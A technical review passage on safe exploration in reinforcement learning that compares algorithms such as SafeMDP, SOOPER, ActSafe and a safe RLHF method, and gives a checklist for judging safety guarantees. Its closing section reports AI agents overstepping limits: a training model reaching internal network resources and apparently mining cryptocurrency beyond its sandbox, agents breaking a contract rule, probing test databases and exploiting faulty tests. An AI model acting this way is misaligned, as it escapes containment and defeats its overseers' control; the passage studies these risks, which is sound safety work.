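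It never falls below Lλ = 0.08, because neighbouring squares really do differ and averaging does not remove the difference. This weakens the guarantee on reward. Once exploration ends, the agent's policy is within 2β̄/(1−γ) of the best policy in the safe area, where β̄ is a precision that the designer chooses but must set above Lλ. With γ = 0.99, the permitted loss is therefore more than 16, out of a maximum of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A smaller λ lowers this minimum, but each average then uses fewer measurements. The safety guarantee has no such minimum and holds for every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

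Murali and colleagues compared their algorithm with SNO-MDP, an earlier method that uses Gaussian processes, on a 40 × 40 map of Martian terrain:

| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time, exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, collecting reward afterwards | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Average reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

They also report 1,979 certified safe states against 674. The first figure cannot be a count of different squares, since the map has only 1,600 and about a sixth of them are unsafe. The gain in speed is more convincing, because it follows from how the algorithm works. But the agent needs more measurements, and the extra speed isn't worth that if each measurement means driving across difficult ground. The Mars test also used the artificial grid's value of L, so it doesn't show how a designer would find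 L for real terrain.

### What lies beyond an unsafe strip

All these methods may miss the best part of the environment. Suppose there is a strip of rotten floor beyond square D, and beyond the strip is a sound area where the warehouse robot could earn 1 per step instead of 0.5. The robot can't drive across the strip. It can't certify the far side from a distance either, because the guaranteed strength falls with every square, so evidence too weak to certify the strip is even weaker for the floor behind it. The robot therefore earns 0.5 less than it could on every step, for as long as it runs. The guarantee still holds, because it is relative only to the best policy in the area the robot can safely reach.

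The same thing happens to an agent that chooses settings for a machine, even if it can switch directly between any two. *BOATS* (2024) gives an example in which settings from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 are safe, and the best is 14. SafeOpt, which SafeMDP builds on, starts in the lower range and finds the best setting there, but never tries 14. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) accepts the same limit for policies, because finding a disconnected safe policy would mean running others that might be unsafe.

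An agent can sometimes get past the gap if it can abandon a trial before it does harm. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) tries unknown settings but switches to a backup policy when the machine nears the edge of the region from which recovery is known to be possible. In a test, it balanced a real pendulum. After 20 trials in the first safe area and 100 more to learn where the backup would work, it searched further and found a second area with slightly better settings. The pendulum never fell. A method without the safety guarantee found similar settings in only 28 trials in one run, with 10 failures, and 18 trials in another, with 7 failures.

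GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best settings only if using them keeps the machine inside the region where a backup works. That guarantee doesn't help a robot whose only route crosses rotten floor. An action that carries the robot over the rotten strip might help, as in ASE's grid, where the agent could jump from one island to another. But the agent must first use similar actions in its safe area to learn where a jump can land, and it must also establish a safe way back.

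## Exploring from a policy known to be safe

SafeMDP and similar algorithms certify states and actions as safe a few at a time, which works on a map but is hard for a car whose position, speed and steering all change continuously. The designer of such a system often already has a complete policy that is safe but mediocre, such as a slow, cautious driving program. The agent can start from that policy, try to improve on it, and switch back while the policy can still keep it safe.

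Most of this work models the task as a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent must keep the expected total of a separate safety cost within a limit. Because the limit applies to the expected total, a single episode can still exceed it.

### Separate tests for reward and safety

Recent methods are optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety cost. They use an action's highest plausible reward to judge whether it is worth trying, and its highest plausible safety cost to judge whether the agent may try it. An agent that was also optimistic about safety cost would try dangerous actions, while one that was also pessimistic about reward might never leave its starting policy.

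Suppose the delivery robot knows a route that earns 0.5 and has a 2% chance of a collision. A collision counts as a safety cost of 1 and ends the delivery, and the limit on the expected cost is 0.1. The robot has a little evidence about a shortcut through the loading bay. Four times as much evidence would halve its margins of error:

| | Shortcut, now | Shortcut, with four times the evidence |
|---|---|---|
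| Reward | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Highest plausible reward | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Worth trying (above 0.5)? | Yes | Yes |
| Collision probability | 0.05 ± 0.08 | 0.05 ± 0.04 |
| Highest plausible safety cost | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Permitted (at most 0.1)? | No | Yes |

The shortcut is probably both better and safe enough, but the robot can't collect the missing evidence by simply taking it. It could go part of the way and turn back, learn from other routes it is already allowed to use, or take the shortcut only on some deliveries. The main methods differ in which of these options they use.

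### How SOOPER uses its fallback

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) calls the starting policy a *prior policy*. Its algorithm, SOOPER, can use a policy trained on recorded data, with a penalty for entering situations the data don't cover, or one trained in a simulator. With a simulator, the designer estimates how far it may differ from reality and trains a policy that meets the safety limit anywhere in that range.

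While it acts, the agent learns a model that predicts the next state and says how uncertain each prediction is. At each step t, its new policy proposes an action, and the agent checks whether:

safety cost so far + γᵗ × (pessimistic cost of taking this action and then following the prior policy) < limit

The agent takes an action if the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of the discounted future cost stays within the limit. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action. Suppose the limit is 1, γ = 0.9, and the agent has used up 0.4 after three steps. If the pessimistic estimate of an action's future cost is 0.7, the total is 0.4 + 0.9³ × 0.7 = 0.91, so the agent may take it. If the estimate is 0.9, the total is 1.06, and the prior policy takes over.

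SOOPER calculates the cost under its average model and adds a penalty at each step in proportion to the model's uncertainty. This avoids searching through every model that fits the data to find the exact worst case. The proof requires a penalty of at least 540 times the uncertainty when γ = 0.9, the state has four dimensions, costs are up to 1, the random noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the confidence limits are two standard deviations wide. An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would then add 5.4 to the estimated cost, when the highest possible true cost is 10.

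The agent trains its new policy inside the learned model, where breaking the limit does no harm. A practice run ends when the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a final reward equal to the least that the prior policy could earn from there. If that reward is 4, the agent learns to avoid the takeover when it could safely earn 6 by continuing, and to accept the takeover when it could earn only 3. The agent also gets a bonus for actions whose results are uncertain, so that it collects data that could improve its reward or show that more policies are safe.

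### A lower limit in place of an upper one

The final reward in these practice runs shows what a prior policy contributes. An optimistic heuristic gives an upper limit on the reward that the agent could earn, while a safe policy gives a lower one:

value of the prior policy ≤ value of the best safe policy ≤ optimistic estimate

The agent uses the upper limit to decide what is worth trying and the lower limit to decide when to stop trying. In search, Shimbo and Ishida stored upper bounds on cost for a similar purpose. Each bound was a cost within which the agent could certainly finish a trip.

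A lower limit can't guide exploration by itself, because a greedy robot that started every estimate at 0.5 might never try the shortcut. So SOOPER still needs its bonus for uncertain actions.

The prior policy also doesn't guarantee that the agent will earn at least as much in every episode as the prior policy would have earned alone. The agent can waste time on an unrewarding detour before the prior policy takes over, and the lower limit covers only what the agent can still earn after that point.

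### What SOOPER guarantees

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted safety cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also bounded the agent's regret over N episodes, compared with the best safe policy. Leaving out constants, it is at most:

Γ^(7/2) × √N

Here Γ measures how much the agent's observations could reveal about the environment. The bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which requires a fairly smooth environment. The designer must know how quickly the dynamics, rewards and costs can change between similar states, and the model's uncertainty estimates must cover its true errors.

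The prior policy must also have a future safety cost, from every state, no higher than that of the best safe policy. A slow driving program that is safe from a standstill might not qualify if it had to take over a car in the middle of a fast corner. When the condition holds, the agent can follow the best safe policy and hand over to the prior policy at any point without raising the expected safety cost. No unsafe region then separates the agent from the best safe policy, so the regret bound, unlike SafeMDP's guarantee, isn't restricted to an area the agent can safely reach.

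In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues replaced the theory's statistical model with a group of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They trained prior policies for five simulated tasks under altered physics, then let SOOPER and three other methods continue learning under the true physics. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit on all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. It also stayed within the limit on a pole-balancing task with only 64 × 64 images as input, and on a navigation task with a prior policy trained from two million recorded steps.

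They then used SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 control decisions per second. The prior policy came from a simple physics simulator. By the end of training, the car earned about twice as much reward as the prior policy, and its safety cost stayed within the limit throughout training. These results are averages over five repeats, so they fit a guarantee about expected cost but don't rule out a bad individual run. The method needs someone to put the car back at the start after each episode. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work both learning without resets and limiting the probability of entering particular states.

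### Exploring first and earning later

SOOPER tries to earn reward while it explores. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier algorithm from the same group that explores first and seeks reward later. It starts with a set of safe policies. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task's rewards and runs whichever permitted policy should provide the most information about the environment. As its model improves, it can show that more policies are safe. After those episodes, it switches to maximizing reward.

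In the theoretical version, a new policy joins the safe set if it is close enough to one already there:

pessimistic cost of the old policy + allowance for the difference between the two ≤ limit

As and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected safety cost stays within the limit in every episode. Their guarantee on reward applies only after the exploration phase, when the policy is within ε of the best one the agent could reach by widening the set in this way. The number of exploration episodes in the theorem grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

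Suppose the starting policy earns 5 per episode and the best safe policy earns 10. If ActSafe explores for 1,000 episodes and earns nothing, its regret is 10,000, twice what the agent would have lost by keeping the starting policy. ActSafe's theorem allows this loss. SOOPER's regret bound includes the exploration episodes, but it leaves out so many constants that it may not rule out the same loss in practice.

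In ten-episode tests on two simulated balancing tasks, ActSafe incurred no safety costs. An exploration method without safety constraints and a version of ActSafe that used only the average model both earned higher rewards but incurred safety costs. For harder tasks with camera images, As and colleagues first gave every method 200,000 steps of practice without any penalty for unsafe behaviour, because a neural network with random initial weights can't predict danger. After that, ActSafe broke the safety limit far less than the other methods. Anyone who uses this set-up needs a safe place for the initial practice.

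Vignola and colleagues test each policy on many randomly drawn models. Instead of having a separate phase of pure exploration, they set a minimum amount of information that the agent must expect to collect in each episode. If the policy with the highest estimated reward meets the minimum, the agent uses it. If no safe policy can meet it, exploration ends. On a simulated pendulum, their method found a good policy faster than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

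### Why the starting policy needs a margin

A starting policy that only just meets the limit leaves no allowance for trying anything else. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show exactly how an agent can use the allowance. Their agent chooses at random, at the start of each episode, between a new policy and the known safe one. If the new policy's pessimistic cost exceeds the limit, the probability of choosing the safe policy is:

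(pessimistic cost − limit) / (pessimistic cost − cost of the safe policy)

For the shortcut this is (0.13 − 0.1)/(0.13 − 0.02), or about 27%. The robot can take the shortcut on the other 73% of deliveries, and the expected cost is at most 0.1. Before it has any evidence, it has to assume that a collision is certain, so it keeps to the known route with probability 92%.

Li and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent uses during learning has zero constraint violation. But the policy includes the random choice of route, so the guarantee doesn't apply to each route separately. Once the robot has picked the shortcut, the collision probability on that delivery could be 13%, and the deliveries that took the other route don't protect someone standing in the loading bay.

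The final policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T episodes. Its main term is also inversely proportional to the square of the safe policy's margin. The margin here is 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08. If it were half as large, the agent would need about 16 times as many episodes to reach the same shortfall.

The theorem by Vignola and colleagues also requires the starting policy's expected cost to be below the limit by some margin Δ in every model that the designer initially considers possible. The expected cost then stays within the limit in every episode with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Exploration ends after a finite number of episodes, with a policy close to the best that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies.

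A small Δ makes this much harder, because the errors of the best randomly drawn model must fit within the margin. With 100 steps per episode, four state dimensions, costs of up to 1, noise of 0.1 and Δ = 1, that model must predict each part of the next state to within 0.000005 everywhere. In practice, learning on a real race car started with a group of neural networks trained on recorded drives. Over three repeats, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that checked only the average prediction had higher safety costs.

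### Reaching a goal without entering danger

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) limits the probability p that the agent enters a dangerous area before it reaches its goal, rather than an average cost.

To build the starting policy, the designer must know one action in every state next to danger whose risk of entering the dangerous area is at most p divided by the maximum number of steps. If p is 1% and a trip takes at most 50 steps, the limit is one in 5,000 per step, which keeps the total risk over the trip to at most 1%. If the known action's risk is below this limit, the starting policy can occasionally try other actions.

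In each episode, the agent looks for a policy that does well under a favourable model and still meets the safety limit after an allowance for uncertainty. If none exists, it uses the starting policy for the whole episode. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policy it uses has at most a probability p of entering danger before reaching the goal. This limit applies to each episode separately, so a p of 1% still allows the agent to enter danger in an average of ten episodes out of 1,000. Their model also lets the agent leave a dangerous state and continue to the goal, so it doesn't fit accidents the agent can't recover from, such as a fall down a shaft.

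Over K episodes, the regret of their basic algorithm grows as √K times 1/(p − risk of the starting policy). With p = 1%, this second factor is 200 if the starting policy's risk is 0.5%, and 1,000 if it is 0.9%. They proved that *entropy regularization*, which adds a reward for spreading choices over several actions, removes this factor from the bound. It also stops the policy from changing abruptly after small changes in the data. In an example with five states, the agent's losses varied much less between episodes with regularization.

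### When nobody has a safe policy

Li and colleagues also considered the case where the designer knows the safe policy but not its safety cost. The agent can then repeat that policy until its estimate of the cost is good enough. For the robot's known route, with a margin of 0.08 and δ = 5%, their formula gives at most about 22,700 such repetitions in a million deliveries. All of these are safe, but the robot learns nothing about the shortcut from them.

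If the designer knows only that some safe policy exists, the agent has to find one by trying policies that may break the limits. One part of the algorithm looks for policies with low safety costs, while another puts more weight on whichever limit they exceed most. The search ends when the evidence shows that the policies tried so far have, on average, stayed below every limit. The agent then uses a random choice among those policies as its safe policy.

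With probability at least 1 − δ, the total violation is at most the length of this first phase times the largest possible cost per episode, and there is none afterwards. Li and colleagues call the violation constant because it doesn't grow with the total number of episodes, but it can still be very large. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a safe policy whose cost is 1 below the limit, the first phase could last on the order of two million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. If each episode can cost up to 10, the guarantee allows a total violation of 20 million, so it is suitable only when the harm can be repaired.

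### Learning from human feedback

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge which of two responses is better. The goal is usually to make the model more helpful while keeping its responses harmless. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that people may read or even use the output of versions of the model that exist only during training. They therefore require each of these versions to meet the limits on harm.

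The starting policy is a model that already meets each limit with some margin, for example one that developers have fine-tuned on good responses. Training then maximises:

helpfulness + η × (sum of the logarithms of the safety margins)

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a margin approaches zero, which pushes the policy away from the limit. With η = 0.1, the strength of this push is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 2 at a margin of 0.05. The algorithm also limits each update so that it uses up at most half of any margin.

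The algorithm estimates the margins from yes-or-no judgements of single responses, without numerical scores for helpfulness or harm, and subtracts an allowance for error. To find out which changes would help, it makes slightly altered copies of the model and has evaluators compare their responses with the original's. The altered copies could also be unsafe, so the guarantee covers them. Chen and colleagues proved that, over T updates, all these policies stay within the limits with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where δ is the risk of a bad estimate in one update. The limits apply to average harmlessness, so an individual response can still be harmful.

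The guarantee requires a great deal of feedback. Halving the permitted shortfall in helpfulness multiplies the number of human judgements by about 256. The experiments used simulated evaluators instead of people. One was a small artificial problem with three safety limits, and the other used a 2024 language model with three billion parameters, of which the original weights stayed fixed and training adjusted only eight added ones. Chen and colleagues compared their method with a *primal-dual* method, which increases the penalty for harm after the policy has broken a limit:

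| | Method by Chen and colleagues | Primal-dual method |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem, little noise: policies that broke a limit | 0% | 66.6% |
| Artificial problem, more noise: policies that broke a limit | 0% | 68.9% |
| Language model: policies that broke the limit | 0% | 43.5% |
| Language model: helpfulness at the end (2.39 at the start) | 2.74 | 2.94 |

Only part of the primal-dual method's advantage came from breaking the limit, since the versions of its language model that stayed within the limit still had an average helpfulness of 2.86. A developer who can keep unsafe versions away from people and needs only one good final model might do better to train with the primal-dual method and pick a version that meets the limit.

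## Judging a claimed guarantee and what it means for safety

A safety theorem may promise less than its abstract suggests, or depend on a number that nobody measured. A reviewer can find most such problems with six questions:

| Question | Failure it catches | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the failure probability cover one step or the whole run? | Small risks add up until an accident is likely | The proof treats each step separately, or multiplies δ by the number of steps |
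| Does the limit apply to an average or to every case? | A few terrible runs disappear among many harmless ones | The constraint contains an expected value, and the results list only means |
| Did anyone know the constants beforehand? | The agent enters unsafe states that its model rates as safe | The code has a round number where the theorem has a formula |
| Does the proof cover the program that ran? | The tested agent has no guarantee | Neural networks or approximations first appear in the experiments |
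| Does the safety cost measure the real harm? | The agent keeps to the limit and does damage anyway | One score both trains and grades the agent |
| Does the world stay the same? | Old evidence certifies something that has become dangerous | New measurements contradict the old confidence limits |

### One step or the whole run

Two very different promises can look almost identical on the page:

per step: for every step t, P(safe at step t) ≥ 1 − δ

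whole run: P(safe at every step t) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, the per-step guarantee allows an average of 50 unsafe steps in 1,000, while the whole-run guarantee allows at most a 5% chance of any unsafe step. To use a per-step guarantee to ensure a 95% chance that all 1,000 steps are safe, the designer has to divide 0.05 by 1,000, which gives a δ of 0.00005. This works even if the risks at different steps are related. If they are independent, δ can rise only to 0.000051. A million steps require a δ of 0.00000005.

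*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) gives an example of a per-step guarantee. If the probability threshold is below 0.5, the method may use the upper end of its confidence interval to classify a setting, so a setting counts as safe if it is plausibly safe. A separate theorem limits the total violation over the run. This limit may suit a robot that can withstand some impacts, but not one that a single fall would destroy.

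The risk of an accident also grows with the number of runs. If 20 robots each have an independent 5% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 64%.

A few test runs without a failure are weak evidence of safety, and many papers report between three and ten runs. If each run had a 5% chance of failure, a tester would need 59 independent runs before the chance of seeing no failures fell below 5%.

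### An average or a worst case

ActSafe and SOOPER both limit the expected safety cost, which is already an average, and experiments can average again over runs. In most of their tests, Wendl and colleagues estimated a policy's cost by averaging a batch of 128 runs, so one run with a cost of 128 and 127 runs with no cost would appear as a cost of 1. Even the largest cost in such results is a batch average, so a reviewer should ask for the cost of the worst single run.

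Experiments may also measure a different quantity from the one in the theorem. SOOPER's theorem limits the discounted cost, while its experiments report the undiscounted cost. This difference is harmless because a run's undiscounted cost can't be lower than its discounted cost. It would be a warning sign if a theorem limited the undiscounted cost but the experiments reported the discounted cost, since discounting can shrink the measured cost of a late disaster to almost nothing.

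### Constants that somebody guessed

SafeOpt, the method for choosing machine settings that SafeMDP builds on, sets its confidence limits β standard deviations above and below its estimate. In the theorem, β depends on the measurement noise and on B, an upper bound on how irregular the unknown function is, as measured by its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of, including those in the SafeMDP and GoSafe experiments, had replaced the formula for β with a rule of thumb, such as a constant value of 2, 3 or 4.

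To find out whether this matters, they generated a random smooth function, added noise to the measurements and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times from random safe starting points:

| How they set β | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with 1% permitted risk, B too low (2.5 instead of 10) | 1,338 |
| Formula with 1% permitted risk, correct B | 0 |

A 1% risk limit allows about 100 failures in 10,000 runs, and the formula produced 13 times that many when the value of B was wrong. It produced no failures in 10,000 runs with the correct B, which is strong evidence that the risk was within the 1% limit.

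How often a guessed β fails depends heavily on the function. In a broader test with 100 random functions and 10,000 sets of measurements for each, limits with β = 2 failed to contain the whole function 27% of the time on average. The standard deviation between functions was 39 percentage points, so the rule must have worked well for some functions and failed most of the time for others, and a test on one easy function would not reveal the problem.

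Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm that B bounds and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a usable value for B. Tuning B by trial and error would undermine the guarantee, because every trial already has to be safe. Choosing an enormous B makes the confidence limits so wide that the agent may never leave its starting set. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type methods in practice as long as they depend on this bound. SOOPER's proof assumes a known bound of the same kind.

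Their own algorithm, LoSBO, needs only the Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of any measurement error. After measuring a value y at x′, it admits a new setting x if:

y − E − L × d(x,x′) ≥ h

This is SafeMDP's safety test with y − E in place of the model's lower confidence limit. The true value at x′ can't be below y − E, so the guarantee is certain, not just probable.

LoSBO still uses β to decide where to measure, but a bad β now slows the search instead of making it unsafe. But there is no proof that the algorithm will explore enough to find the best setting. It also depends on L, which an engineer might get from physics or a detailed simulation. In the SafeOpt tests above, the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine whose behaviour is unknown.

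Another option is to assume nothing about the safety function. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) does this, but the designer must then accept a violation rate above zero. At a rate of 1%, about ten of every 1,000 trials may be unsafe.

### The program, the harm and the changing world

SOOPER's theorem requires uncertainty estimates that cover the model's true errors, but the program that Wendl and colleagues ran estimated uncertainty from disagreement among neural networks. If the networks all learned the same mistake, they would disagree little, and the program would treat a wrong prediction as reliable. The program also had to learn the rewards and safety costs from data. A reviewer has to weigh the theorem separately from the program's good results on the race car, because the theorem applies to a related program and gives no failure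 probability for the one that ran.

A proof can also be correct but rely on a definition of safety that leaves out real hazards. In the Mars test by Murali and colleagues, a square counted as unsafe if its slope exceeded 29 degrees. A rover could stay within that limit and still sink into loose sand on level ground.

Their algorithm also intersects each new confidence interval with all the earlier ones, so that the safe set never shrinks. This is sound as long as the environment doesn't change. Suppose the warehouse robot has established that a square can bear between 550 and 650 kg, and a leaking pipe then weakens it to 350 kg. The lower limit will not drop below 550 kg, whatever the robot measures afterwards. Once the new interval no longer overlaps the old one, an assumption must have failed, and a well-designed program would stop. This may happen late, because the algorithm averages new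 measurements with all the old ones.

### A search guarantee under the six questions

Koenig's bound on the first trip of LRTA* is the sum of the initial underestimation errors across all states, plus the initial estimate at the start state. It covers the whole trip, involves no probability and holds however the agent breaks ties, so it passes the first two checks.

This guarantee has no smoothness constants, but the designer must know that no initial estimate is too high. In the line of four rooms A–B–C–Goal, suppose the estimate for C starts at 10 instead of 0. A robot starting in B now goes back and forth to A until A's estimate has also risen to 10. It takes 12 or 14 moves to make a two-move trip, while the formula gives a limit of −4. Only someone who already knows the true distances could spot the mistake from the negative limit. On a real map, the usual symptom would be a robot that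 keeps avoiding a good route.

The proof covers the program if the agent looks one move ahead. Thomas and Ruml showed that an agent using Korf's original rule for deeper lookahead can move back and forth forever, so a programmer who increases the lookahead to improve performance can lose the guarantee.

The bound limits only the number of moves, so it doesn't cover collisions or anything else. It also requires a fixed map. A door that locks behind the robot can create a dead end, which makes the bound infinite. A new shortcut can make previously correct estimates too high, and the robot may then never use the shortcut. The guarantee is about as strong as one can be for a sliding-tile puzzle, but a reviewer assessing a robot in a busy building should treat it as a claim about the map, not the building itself.

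### A safe-training guarantee under the same questions

The guarantee by Chen and colleagues for training from human feedback holds with probability at least 1 − Tδ over T updates. That is a whole-run promise if δ is small enough, but the experiments used larger values:

| | Updates, T | δ | Guaranteed probability, 1 − Tδ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem | 2,000 | 0.05 | −99 |
| Language model | 300 | 0.1 | −29 |

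The theorem's lower bound on the probability is −99, which every probability satisfies, so it guarantees nothing about these runs. The fix recommended in the theory is to divide δ by T, which has a fairly small drawback. A 95% guarantee over 2,000 updates would require δ to be 0.000025. Because δ appears only inside a logarithm, the allowances for sampling error would grow by about half.

In the language-model test, each response received a harmlessness score between 0 and 5, and the limit required only an average of at least 2.25. A model could meet that limit with 55% of its responses close to 0 and the rest close to 5.

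One constant in the algorithm describes how sharply the safety values can curve as the model changes. For the artificial problem, the researchers set it to five times the largest curvature they had measured along the runs. That margin is generous, but a developer needs the constant before the first run, when there are no measurements to base it on.

The program also altered the trial copies of each policy by far more than the proof allows. With three safety limits and the settings of the artificial problem, the theorem permits alterations of at most about 0.0000005, even using the researchers' own estimate of how fast safety can change. The program made smaller alterations as the estimated safety margin shrank, but never smaller than 0.05, about 100,000 times the permitted size. Reducing the alterations this way is a sensible precaution, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

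Harmlessness scores from an existing scoring model stood in for real harm. The simulated judges based their answers on these scores, and the researchers used the same scores to evaluate the result, so training and evaluation would both have missed any kind of harm the scoring model overlooked. The prompts also came from one fixed collection, and the public will ask other things.

No policy broke a limit in ten repeats at each noise level of the artificial problem or in three repeats with the language model. Even if each run had a 60% chance of breaking a limit, all three language model runs would stay within the limits about 6% of the time. The comparison with the primal-dual method, which often broke the limits in the same tests, is much better evidence. It shows that the cautious updates make a large difference, but it does not measure how likely a violation is.

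### Language-model agents with real tools

Safe exploration became a standard topic in AI safety with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that listed it among five practical research problems. Their example was a cleaning robot that should try different ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Wendl and colleagues still cite the paper for the need to explore safely, and for *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted.

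The problem now also affects language models that act through software tools. Developers train these agents by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, so the agents try sequences of actions that nobody has checked. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) calls this "unsafe exploration" and lists examples such as deleting files, running arbitrary code and making irreversible requests to other systems.

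A rising reward curve doesn't measure side effects that the reward leaves out, so somebody has to watch for them separately. *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' own account of building an agent model called ROME, describes one such case. A commercial firewall reported a burst of security violations from their training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic patterns consistent with cryptocurrency mining. Nobody had instructed the model to do any of this, and the activity went beyond its intended sandbox. The developers first learned of it from the firewall, not from their training curves.

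*ClawsBench* (2026) analysed 7,224 attempts by finished agents at office tasks in simulated workspaces. The agents used six models and four *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. In one task, a legal document forbade changes to contracts until the client had been notified. Agents broke this rule in 0% to 67% of attempts, depending on the model and harness. Agents also probed the test system, for example by trying to open its databases. One model made 377 probing calls in one harness and none in another. A safety result for a model may therefore not hold for the same model in a different harness, much as a proof about an algorithm may not hold for the program that implements it.

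None of the theorems in the preceding sections covers such an agent. The methods that widen a safe set rely on similar actions having similar consequences, but similar computer commands often have very different ones. Changing one character can turn a command that empties a temporary folder into one that deletes a year's work, so no useful Lipschitz constant exists. The method by Chen and colleagues comes closest, but they tested it only on single responses from a model without tools.

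### Sandboxes and simulators

The main alternative is to let the agent make its mistakes where they can't do harm. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats this as non-negotiable. An agent that can submit or delete things on a website must practise on a copy of the site, on imitation back-end systems or in a mode that simulates actions without carrying them out. Otherwise, according to the guide, exploration could trigger one irreversible action ten thousand times in the middle of the night.

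A resettable copy of the environment satisfies the assumption behind the classic theorems, because the developer can undo every mistake made inside it. Such copies are also practical at scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the system on which DeepSeek trains its agents. In one test, the system started 8,192 containers (separate software environments) on ten machines and finished all their tasks in about 35 minutes.

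Containment is the weak point. The published DSec experiments measured loading speed, memory use and processor sharing, but did not test whether an agent could get out. Stronger isolation also reduces the number of sandboxes that fit on each machine. *The Missing Half* (2026) points out that developers may deliberately loosen restrictions so that an agent can use its tools, and that several open-source training programs for coding agents have no sandbox. It adds that harmful behaviour during training typically requires special conditions and may not appear in every project.

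The run-level arithmetic also applies to containment. For a 95% chance that nothing harmful escapes during a million practice attempts, the risk per attempt can be at most 5 in 100 million. The risk also depends on earlier attempts. If an escape happens to help with a task, training rewards it and makes another more likely. *Let It Flow* warns of a similar effect inside the sandbox, where faulty tests reward bad solutions and the agent learns to exploit them.

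Even a perfect sandbox would leave the two-worlds problem. An agent can't discover the shaft by practicing in an imitation system that lacks it. If the sandbox restores deleted records at each reset, an agent might learn that deleting a troublesome record is the quickest way past an error, and then do the same to a live database. The survey mentions ToolEmu, which uses a language model to imitate tools so that testers don't have to build each one. This makes broad testing easier, but it can reveal only the dangers that the model reproduces. When SOOPER's starting policy comes from a simulator, its safety depends on an estimate of how far the simulator may differ from reality. A developer of office agents would need a similar estimate of how far an imitation office may differ from a real one.

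*What Broke & Why* therefore recommends moving towards the live system in stages. Everything up to the final rehearsal happens in a sandbox without irreversible actions, and in live use a person must approve each risky action. Besides completed tasks, the guide recommends measuring things such as how often the agent breaks a rule, gets stuck in a loop or hands a problem to a person, and how often attempts to undo its actions succeed. The last measure is especially important because it directly tests whether mistakes on that system are recoverable.
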